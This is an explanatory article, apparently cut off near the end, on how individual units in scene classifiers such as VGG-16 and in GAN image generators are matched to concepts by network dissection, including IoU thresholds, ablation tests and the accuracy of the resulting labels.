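# Individual units in image classifiers and image generators: matching them to concepts, switching them off and on, and what this shows about context

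## Units, scene classifiers and image generators

A convolutional neural network transforms a grid of numbers through a series of layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position of the grid. Many image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category such as "kitchen", have this design. So do many image generators, which turn random numbers into a picture. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning a single filter together with the values it produces across the image. VGG-16, a much-studied classifier, has 4,224 units. Training adjusts the weights until the network as a whole does its task. No one chooses what each unit responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

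Some units are active wherever an image shows something people have a name for, such as trees or lamps. We can ask whether a unit that is active on trees matches trees or any patch of green texture, how switching it off would change the network's answer or picture, and how much that effect depends on the rest of the image. For example, switching on units for doors might produce a door on a wall but nothing in the sky. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies these questions in a scene classifier and scene generators, which are the worked examples here.

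### One photograph through a classifier

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, compared classifiers of 11 to 19 layers with weights. VGG-16 is a 16-layer version. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each covering a square of 3 by 3 pixels, so a filter needs 27 weights: one per colour at each of nine positions. At a given spot the filter multiplies its weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Then it does the same one pixel further on. The grid of results is the unit's activation map. In symbols, the activation of unit *u* at position *p* is

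$$a_u(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_u + \sum_{k}\sum_{d} w_{u,k,d}\; a_k(p+d)\Big)$$

where *k* runs over the channels of the layer below, *d* over the nine positions of the square, *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the constant.

The second layer processes the 64 maps as the first processed the three colours, and each later layer does the same with the maps below it. A pooling step after every two or three layers keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width of every map. The number of units per layer grows as the maps shrink. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 map, and each of its filters has 4,608 weights spread over the 512 maps below. After one more pooling step, three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, reduce the maps to one score per class. A softmax function then converts the scores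 into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Depth also widens a unit's field of view, the part of the photograph that can influence it. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters cover a 5 by 5 square of the input, and three cover 7 by 7. Pooling widens it faster, because one step on the halved grid equals two on the grid before it. In VGG-16, each position in conv5_3 has a field of view 196 pixels on a side, which is most of the image. A unit that appears to follow lamps could therefore be reacting in part to the bed next to the lamp.

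In practice, the area that influences a unit seems to be much smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it in an older and shallower classifier. They took the images that activated a unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each with a different 11 by 11 pixel patch covered, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the first pooled layer, the measured field was about 18 pixels across, compared with a theoretical 19. In the last pooled layer, it was 72 pixels, compared with a theoretical 195, with a wide spread. So the surroundings influence a deep unit less than the architecture allows, at least for the images that activate it most.

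### Scene labels and what they leave out

The version of VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues analyzed sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It was trained on Places365, one of several subsets of a larger database. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Places*, 2016) built that database by searching the web for scene names combined with adjectives ("messy", "sunny") and paying crowd workers to reject pictures that did not fit. The standard training set has 1,803,460 photographs, with between 3,068 and 5,000 in each class. Each photograph has one label, the name of the scene.

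Bau and colleagues report that the network picks the right label for 53.3% of photographs held back from training. Random guessing among the 365 labels would be right 0.27% of the time. Zhou and colleagues, who built the database, get 55.2% from the same design by averaging the scores over ten crops of each picture. Some of the errors arise because a photograph can fit more than one label. For one photograph of people camping in a junkyard, labelled "junkyard", the network's first choice was "campsite". The correct label is among the network's five best guesses about 85% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that a single label can describe many of these places.

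Scene classifiers became the usual test case because their training labels don't name the objects in each scene. A dog unit in an object classifier is not very surprising, since the network was trained on thousands of pictures labelled "dog" or with the name of a breed. A scene classifier has no label for a lamp or a bed, and nothing in its training data marks where the lamp is in a bedroom photograph. If one of its units responds to lamps anyway, the network has learned to detect lamps as a useful step towards classifying scenes.

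The 2014 paper gives a second reason. It is hard to say in advance which parts of an object a machine should use. We have names for the eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might recognise faces just as well from fragments that have no name. It is easier to agree on the parts of a bedroom, such as the bed, side table, lamp and walls. If a scene classifier uses parts at all, a person looking at its units has a fair chance of recognising them.

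### How object units came to light

For their 2014 experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on an earlier edition of the same database, with 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene classes. The network reached 50.0% accuracy. Its last pooled layer has 256 units, each with a 6 by 6 map. For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most, cut each one down to the region responsible, and showed the set to crowd workers. Workers typed a name of their own choosing for what the pictures had in common, then marked the pictures that did not fit. They also put the name into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers mixed in three pictures that plainly did not belong, to catch careless work.

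A unit's precision was the share of pictures that fitted its name. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among those, units in early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, while late layers had many more units for objects and scenes. The last pooled layer contained 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, and each lamp unit responded most to a different type of lamp. The researchers ran the same test on a network of identical design that had learned object categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs. The scene network had more object units, although only the ImageNet network was trained with object labels.

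The workers saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so their names may not describe what the unit does at moderate activation. Also, 115 of the 256 units detected no object. The paper attributes this either to incomplete learning or to a second kind of representation, based on textures or parts, that works alongside the object-based one.

Scene labels carry indirect evidence about objects, so the object units are not wholly untaught. The researchers counted how many units followed each kind of object. These counts had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and of 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which the object is the most informative clue. Units seem to form for the objects that help to tell scenes apart. For example, five of VGG-16's 365 classes concern aviation, among them "runway" and "hangar". None is "airplane", and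 pictures in those classes do not always contain one, but unit 150 of the last convolutional layer still follows airplanes. Bau and colleagues tested this unit on ImageNet pictures, which were not used in training. A simple threshold on the unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Asking people about every unit is slow. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored units automatically by measuring how much each unit's active regions overlap with the pixels of a known concept. Researchers still use scene photographs to study units. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), for example, uses them to test labels from a knowledge graph, a structured database of concepts and their relations.

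### One random vector through a generator

A generator runs in the other direction, from a short list of numbers to an image. The kind that matters here is one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Two networks train against each other. The generator *G* turns a random vector *z* into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes an image *x* and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. The authors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Formally, the two play

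$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a probability near one, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near zero. Training the discriminator pushes the sum up. The generator affects only the second term, and training it pushes that term down. Training alternates between small updates to each network. In theory, it ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of one half.

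During training, the generator learns from a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of its weights so that the discriminator would rate the image as more real. The generator never receives a photograph. Training also uses no scene labels, so any concepts its units come to match are learned without the indirect help that a classifier gets from labels like "runway".

Bau and colleagues examined the generators of Progressive GANs. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, trained these GANs by starting with images of 4 by 4 pixels and adding layers to both networks during training, so that the networks learned coarse layout first and fine detail later. They mostly replaced the loss given above with one based on a distance between the sets of real and generated images, but the two networks have the same roles.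 The discriminator is discarded after training.

One of these generators makes pictures of kitchens and was trained on 2.21 million kitchen photographs. It takes 512 random numbers and passes them through 15 convolutional layers. The first layers have 512 units each, and each unit produces a map of 4 by 4 positions. The maps double in width and height at intervals, to 8 by 8 at layer 4 and 16 by 16 at layer 5, and the number of units falls in later layers. Layer 14 has 32 units with maps at the full 256 by 256 resolution, and layer 15 combines these maps into the red, green and blue values of the picture. A position on the 8 by 8 grid of layer 4 therefore corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture, though the filters of later layers spread its influence to neighbouring patches.

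In a classifier, units that match colours and edges appear in early layers, and units that match objects appear in later ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, found a different order in a generator of living rooms. Almost no unit in the first layer matched an object. Many did in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. This order makes sense because the network has to determine that there is a sofa before it can generate the pixels of the upholstery.

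### Following an object and causing one

A classifier's unit responds to an existing image, so one can test a unit that follows steam trains by erasing the train from a photograph and measuring how the unit's activation changes. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing units in words, includes such a test on Places365. When only the steam train was removed from the scene, the matching unit's activation dropped almost to zero. This test shows what activates the unit, but not whether later layers use its output to compute the score for "train station" or any other class.

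A generator computes the image from its units, the reverse of a classifier. Unit 381 of the kitchen generator is active where lamp shades appear, but it cannot be detecting them, because it activates before the image exists. As Bau and colleagues stress, it is part of the computation that makes the image. The overlap does not show that the unit produces the lamp shades, because its map would line up with them just as well if earlier layers drove both unit 381 and a separate group of units that produced the lamp shades.

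Unit 314 of the same generator matches windows. The researchers took 800 generated kitchens in which windows fill more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they do not, and a threshold on the unit's peak activation separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy. Yet the generator often produces large windows while unit 314 is inactive. The unit therefore predicts windows fairly well, but the generator can produce them without it, presumably because other units can render them too. Comparing the unit's activation maps with pictures shows only a correlation, not whether the unit contributes to a window when it is active. Testing that requires setting the unit to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and checking whether the window is still there.

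## Matching a unit to a concept

Before researchers can switch off a generator's window units, they have to find them among thousands of others. Network dissection does this by labelling each unit with the concept whose pixels best match the places where the unit is most active. Bau and colleagues designed the 2017 version for classifiers and later changed it twice, for *GAN Dissection* and for the 2020 study, in ways that affect which units get a label.

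### From activation map to label

The procedure needs pictures with concepts marked pixel by pixel. For the 2017 version, Bau and colleagues merged five annotated collections into a dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) A program assigned one colour name to every pixel, and human annotators supplied the other labels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. An average colour appears in 59,250 images, an average object in 491 and an average scene in 38.

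The researchers run every Broden image through the trained network and store each unit's activation map. The network itself doesn't change. Then they set a threshold for each unit. Units differ in scale, and an activation of 5 may be routine for one and exceptional for another, so a single threshold for all of them would make some units look active everywhere and others nowhere. The threshold *T* of unit *u* is the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images:

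$$P(a_u > T_u) = 0.005$$

An activation map is much smaller than the picture. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each value stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The procedure therefore enlarges the map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. The unit's mask, *M*, consists of every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

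The mask can now be laid over the annotation. If *L* is the set of pixels that annotators marked as concept *c* in image *x*, the score of unit *u* for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that the unit's mask and the concept share, and the denominator counts the pixels that at least one of them covers. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match. Because the sums run over the whole dataset before the division, a unit for cats scores lower both for missing cats and for being active in pictures without one. The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category, since a picture labeled only for texture can't be used to check for objects.

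The procedure repeats this for every pair of unit and concept. Each unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, even if several concepts pass the cut-off of 4%. A unit with no IoU above 4% gets no label. To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that label at least one unit, which they call unique detectors, so twenty units labeled "tree" add only one to the count.

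The result depends on the list of concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, gives the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which goes unlabelled because Broden has no entry for it. A unit might also match the legs of wooden stools very well but have a low IoU, because the closest label is "chair" and legs are a small part of a chair. The enlarged maps may also be off by a few pixels, which reduces the overlap.

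### Three versions of the procedure

People cannot label a generator's images in advance, because every image it makes is new. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which concept. It can find 336 classes of objects, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. To find units that specialise in parts of objects, the team also split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a separate concept.

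They also changed the threshold. Instead of giving each unit one fixed active area, they chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(a_u > t;\; s_c)}{H(a_u > t,\; s_c)}$$

Here *s* is the concept mask from the segmentation model. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is above the threshold at a pixel reduces our uncertainty about whether that pixel belongs to the concept. *H* is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both facts. Their ratio is zero when the two masks are unrelated and one when each mask determines the other. The researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest ratio on a set of images separate from those used for scoring.

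In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues went back to using a fixed share of each unit's values, now the top 1%, and applied the same segmentation model and thresholds to a classifier and a generator. The model detects 1,825 concepts, most of which are parts made by splitting objects. For the classifier, they scored units on the 36,500 validation photographs of Places365. A unit with a 14 by 14 map produces about 7.2 million values on these photographs, so the top 1% contains about 72,000.

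| | 2017 version | *GAN Dissection* | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Broden | Generated images | Photographs or generated images |
| Source of concept masks | Mostly human annotation | Segmentation model | Segmentation model |
| Concepts | 1,197, including scenes and textures | 336 objects and their halves, 29 parts, 25 materials | 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours |
| Threshold | Top 0.5% of the unit's values | Chosen for each unit and concept | Top 1% of the unit's values |
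| Rule for a match | IoU above 4% | IoU above 5%, pixel accuracy above 75% | IoU above 4% |

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree. This second condition is easy to meet when a concept covers few pixels. If doors cover 4% of the pixels, an empty mask agrees with the door mask on the other 96%.

A segmentation model saves annotation work, but it makes mistakes. The 2020 model's average IoU is 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. A unit can therefore score low because of the model's errors as well as its own. The model also does worse on pictures unlike those it was trained on. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that often produced distorted pictures of bedrooms, some units got the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". They removed many of these false labels by ignoring units that were most active in unrealistic images.

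More recent variants keep the IoU and widen the choice of labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed list with a segmentation model that accepts any text description. Other work builds labels from several concepts joined by logical operators, such as "bed or sofa". For these combined labels, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) splits the IoU into counts that separate pixels with one concept label from pixels with several.

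### How strict is a cut-off of 4%?

An IoU of 4% can be several times higher than chance would produce. Suppose a unit's mask covers 1% of all pixels in a set of pictures and beds cover 4%. If the unit had nothing to do with beds, 4% of its mask would still fall on beds by chance, which is 0.04% of all pixels. The two masks together would cover 1 + 4 − 0.04 = 4.96%, and the IoU would be 0.04 / 4.96, or about 0.8%.

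Now suppose that 60% of the unit's mask lies on beds. The overlap is 0.6% of all pixels and the IoU is 0.6 / 4.4, or about 14%. Even if the whole mask lay on beds, the IoU would be only 1 / 4, or 25%, because the mask is too small to cover the beds completely. In general, when the mask covers a share *m* of the pixels, the concept a share *c* and the overlap a share *o*:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{o}{m + c - o}$$

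| Share of the unit's mask that lies on beds | Overlap, as a share of all pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (chance) | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 19% | 0.19% | 4% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 100% | 1% | 25% |

The cut-off is thus well above chance but far from strict. A unit can be labeled "bed" even if about 81% of its active area lies outside beds. But a unit that scores 14% is a better match than it may seem, because it could score at most 25%. The airplane unit in VGG-16, for example, has an IoU of 9.0%.

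When a concept is larger than the mask, the IoU can't exceed the mask's area divided by the concept's area, *m* / *c*. With a mask of 1%, a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach 4%, even if the unit is never active anywhere else. With the 2017 mask of 0.5%, the limit is one eighth of all pixels. Very small concepts can't reach 4% either, because most of the mask has to fall outside them. With a mask of 1%, this rules out any concept that covers less than 0.04% of the pixels.

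Colours come closest to the upper limit. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. The highest possible IoU for such a colour is 5.5% with the 2017 threshold and 11% with the 2020 one. A common colour, such as the grey of roads and walls, may be unable to pass in the 2017 version. A low count of colour units is therefore weak evidence that a layer does not respond to colour.

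*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 4% cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It also points out that only a small fraction of units pass, even in ResNet, the network Bau and colleagues found most interpretable. The first criticism seems fair to us when it concerns what a single label means, since a unit that barely passes is mostly active on other things. But the IoU can't be read as a percentage of agreement, because the size of the concept limits it.

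The arithmetic also gives a reason not to set the cut-off lower. For a mask of 1%, the IoU expected by chance is at most 1%, whatever the size of the concept. The cut-off is at least four times that, and at least eight times in the 2017 version. But this comparison assumes one concept picked in advance, while the procedure picks the best of more than a thousand. Active pixels also come in clumps, so a rare concept could score well by luck. Random mixtures of a layer's units are a more realistic baseline, and they match far fewer concepts than the units do.

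Bau and colleagues report that using a different cut-off changes the number of labelled units in every network but not the order of the networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than any single count.

The activation threshold determines the size of the mask, and changing it can also change a unit's label. In the extended study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the threshold from the top 0.25% to the top 4% of activations. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed some objects, and looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit responds to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both is "brown".

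Part of this shift may come from the ceiling, since a larger mask can match large concepts better. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found the same shift from objects to colours in 100 randomly chosen units, but argues that mask size does not explain it. High and low bands of activation give different kinds of labels even when the bands are equally wide. The paper concludes that a unit recognises different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, a label from the top 0.5% or 1% of activations describes only the unit's strongest responses.

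### Where objects, parts and colours appear

The simplest picture of the layers comes from AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, in this case trained to recognise scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues collected short human descriptions of its units, kept those that other people confirmed, and sorted them by type.

| Layer | Units | Confirmed | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
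|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 described units follow colours or textures. In the last, 151 of 194 follow objects, parts or scenes. The automatic labels show the same change from layer to layer, though they sometimes differ from people's descriptions of individual units. For example, people described one conv4 unit as a window detector, but the procedure matched it to the texture "chequered".

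According to the 2020 study, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, conv5_3, has units for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 has units for 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Both layers have 512 units with maps of the same size, so neither the number of units nor the resolution of the maps explains the difference. The rise in object classes and slight fall in parts would make sense if later units combine parts into objects, but the counts don't show which units feed into which.

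Layer 5, in the middle of the kitchen generator, matches more distinct objects and parts than any other layer. It has 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units. Parts outnumber objects here, the reverse of VGG-16. Bau and colleagues used the same list of concepts for both networks, so the large number of parts on the list does not explain the difference.

It is less clear how much of the peak is due to the generator's design. In the first layers, one value of a unit's map covers 64 by 64 pixels of the finished picture. A map this coarse could hardly outline a lamp, even if the unit helped to produce one. After layer 6 the number of units falls, which leaves fewer chances for a match. The living room generator in *GAN Dissection* also peaks in the middle, under a different threshold, so the peak is not limited to kitchens.

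Generators for different scenes have different object units. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference room generator has separate units for a person's head and body. Many units can also match the same object. In layer 4 of the living room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas, and in layer 3 of a dining room generator, 31 match tables or parts of tables.

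The best of these units match their concepts closely. One table unit has an IoU of 34% and one sofa unit has 29%, on tables and sofas of many shapes and colours. These scores are this high partly because the threshold is flexible. If the mask were fixed at 1% of the pixels, an IoU of 34% would be possible only for a concept that covers less than 3% of them, and tables presumably cover more than that in pictures of dining rooms.

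### Effects of training data and task

In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several classifiers. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The extended study added DenseNet, which came second. The researchers conclude that deeper networks have more interpretable units. However, a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept, and the last layer of ResNet has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

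As in the 2014 experiment, networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on objects. Bau and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise human actions from the last-layer activations of various networks. Accuracy was generally higher for networks whose units matched more object classes. But the best results came from a ResNet trained on objects, even though its units matched fewer object classes than those of the same ResNet trained on scenes.

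The training task affects which concepts a network's units match more than the choice of photographs does. The 2017 study included AlexNets trained by self-supervision, which uses the pictures or videos themselves as the training signal instead of human labels. Their tasks included reassembling a picture cut into pieces, colouring a black-and-white photograph, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that goes with a scene. These networks had many texture units but few object units. The colouring network had almost no colour units because it never received a colour picture as input. The sound network developed some object units, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises.

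Bau and colleagues concluded that self-supervision is much weaker than a large labelled dataset at producing units for concepts. But their later work found units for sofas, ovens and trees in GANs, which are also trained without human labels. They also suggested that units come to represent what the task requires. This fits both findings, because a network trained to colour images can colour a lawn from its texture, while a generator of living rooms has to produce a whole sofa.

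Training a network on full sentences seems to produce object units as well as training it on class labels does. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to write captions for photographs, and many object units appeared in its last convolutional layer.

The extended study also tracked units through retraining. When an AlexNet trained on objects was retrained on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. In the opposite direction, 135 did. Where the label changed, the old and new concepts often looked alike. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. Of the 117 units that changed in the move from objects to scenes, 47 had old and new concepts with a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour. Only 13 switched to a similar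 kind of object, so units seem to carry over mostly visual form from one task to the next.

### Effects of how the network is trained

To test training methods, Bau and colleagues started from an AlexNet trained on scenes and changed one thing at a time. Three copies with different random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of labelled units and the same accuracy, 50.0%. In this network, then, the number of labelled units depended little on the starting weights.

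Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Without dropout, the network had more texture units and fewer object units, and its accuracy fell slightly to 49.2%.

Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, had a larger effect. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concept units. The researchers' intuition is that the rescaling makes it easier for training to spread a concept over several units. The result may not extend far beyond AlexNet, because ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalization and had the largest numbers of unique detectors.

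Widening the last convolutional layer helped it match more concepts, up to a point. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and averaged each unit's map before the final classification. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, and the layer matched many more concepts. Because they also changed the end of the network, we can't credit the whole gain to width. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of matched concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that scene classification may not require more.

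Object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, early in a run of 300,000. Bau and colleagues found no sign that units as a group start as texture detectors and then become object detectors. However, two individual units in the extended study first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other airplanes. Cars and airplanes are usually on roads and runways, so these units may have learned to detect the surroundings before the object, but two units are too few to show how common this is.

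In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues dissected layer 4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training. As training progressed, more units matched objects, the units matched more kinds of objects, and the average IoU rose. They interpreted this as the network gradually learning the structure of a bedroom. That is probably right, but some of the increase may come from the measurement, because a Progressive GAN starts with small, coarse pictures, and the segmentation model is less reliable on pictures that don't look like photographs.

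Changes that made the generated images more realistic also produced more concept units. One of them gives the discriminator information about how much the images in a batch differ, which discourages the generator from repeating the same picture. With this change, the number of different objects, parts and materials that matched a unit rose by more than 40%. Adding a step that normalizes the values at each position raised the number of matching units by a further 19%.

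### Newer architectures

Many current image networks are vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels in their main layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, often 768 long. The nearest equivalent of a unit is one position in that list, followed across all patches. Each patch can take in information from all the others in every layer, including the first, so the design doesn't force simple concepts to come first.

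In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in all 12 layers of four vision transformers and in five layers of a ResNet-50. Colours are the largest category in the first layer of every transformer, and one transformer has 19 first-layer units labelled "green". Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, objects and living things dominate the late ones, and colours have almost disappeared by the last layer. The number of different concepts roughly doubles from the early layers to the late ones. ResNet-50 has the same general order, with more textures and patterns in the middle.

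These results can't be compared directly with the counts for VGG-16, because Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect instead of IoU. CLIP-Dissect uses a separate network that matches images with text to find the word that best fits the images that activate a unit most. It ignores where in the image the unit is active. They also kept only the units with above-average scores in each layer, which leaves about 310 to 330 of 768 units in every transformer layer. The study therefore shows how the kinds of concepts change across layers, but not whether late layers have more interpretable units than early ones.

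Three of the four transformers learned without class labels, so they provide new evidence on the 2017 result about self-supervision. DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabelled images, has a high share of units for living things in its late layers. MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, is closer to the old AlexNets, and nearly half of the labelled units in its middle layers are for textures and materials. Self-supervised networks seem able to have many object units, depending on the task and perhaps on the amount of data.

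Labels for units in the final layers of recent networks are often very specific. *LINE* gives examples from ResNet-50 and DINOv3, including "king penguin", "street sign" and "wooden spoon". It scores a label by how well the unit's activation separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and these three score 0.99 or more out of 1. These are selected examples, so we can learn little from them about the average unit.

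The original 4% cut-off is also still used, though often for directions (weighted combinations of units) instead of single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a ResNet-18, and 407 of them passed. They match 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects and 22 textures but only one colour. These results depend heavily on the list of concepts. The 2020 version of network dissection has no scene concepts, so it would have no suitable label for the largest group.

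For generators, the closest recent evidence comes from diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined learned features rather than single units. Most of these features cover one meaningful region, such as a face, a hat or the food on a plate. The maps that best outline the final picture come from a block inside the network, not the last one. This resembles the peak in the middle of a GAN, but the comparison is loose because it rests on looking at example maps rather than on a count. The outlines also get more accurate over the steps.

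*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran network dissection on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional design) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For the transformer, the researchers arranged each unit's patch values in a grid to make a map they could compare with Broden's annotations. They repeated the labelling many times on resampled sets of images and checked how often each unit received its most frequent label. The labels were most stable in the transformer and varied most in ConvNeXt.

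## How accurate unit labels are

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check the labels of the 2017 version on an AlexNet trained on scenes, whose units people had already described. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase came from either network dissection or another person. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human ones.

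The gap was wider in the first layer, where raters accepted 37% of the dissection labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attributed this to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of first-layer units well. The 71% for the last layer covers only the easier units, the 194 of 256 that had a confirmed human description. Raters therefore approved the labels of about 138 units, a little over half the layer.

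The team later ran a similar check on the living room generator. Five to nine crowd workers looked at the top images of each of the 512 units in layer 4 and typed one or two words to describe the highlighted patches. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word. Network dissection gave a confident label, with an IoU above 5%, to 154 of these 201. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 units, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa". A second group of raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels (almost 97%).

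That figure leaves out 47 units for which people agreed on a word but dissection had no confident label. Of all 201 units, 74% had an acceptable label, close to the 71% for AlexNet.

Some of those 47 units went unlabelled because the segmentation model has no class for their concept. One unit, for example, is active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. Raters rejected the five labels because they judged each unit by its top 20 images, while dissection counted pixels in 1,000. One unit's top images mostly highlight sofas, so raters called it a sofa unit. In the larger sample it is mostly active on ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling". Raters marked that label as wrong, although it may describe the unit's usual behaviour better than theirs.

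### Missed butterflies and false alarms

Checking a unit's top images doesn't show how many sofas it misses, or how often it is moderately active on something else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) based their objection on these two kinds of error in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran an AlexNet trained on ImageNet over about 1.3 million photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Then they compared several measures of how closely each of 5,210 units follows a class.

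Their main example is unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer. Unlike a channel, which produces a map, this unit has one value per photograph. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. This precision of 98% is well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But the full set of photographs contains 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only the top 60 includes 5% of them and misses the other 1,182. The unit's activation is zero for 72 of the Monarchs.

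A lower threshold catches more butterflies and lets in more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{hit rate} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The hit rate is the share of Monarch photographs that activate the unit above a threshold, and the specificity is the share of other photographs that stay below it. The score is the sum of the two minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect unit scores 1. The Monarch unit scores 0.82 at its best threshold, but by the researchers' count more than 99% of the photographs above that threshold show something else.

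None of the units they examined responds more strongly to every photograph of one class than to any photograph of another class. The closest is another Monarch unit, in the second fully connected layer, but only 8% of Monarch photographs activate it above the threshold needed to exclude every other class.

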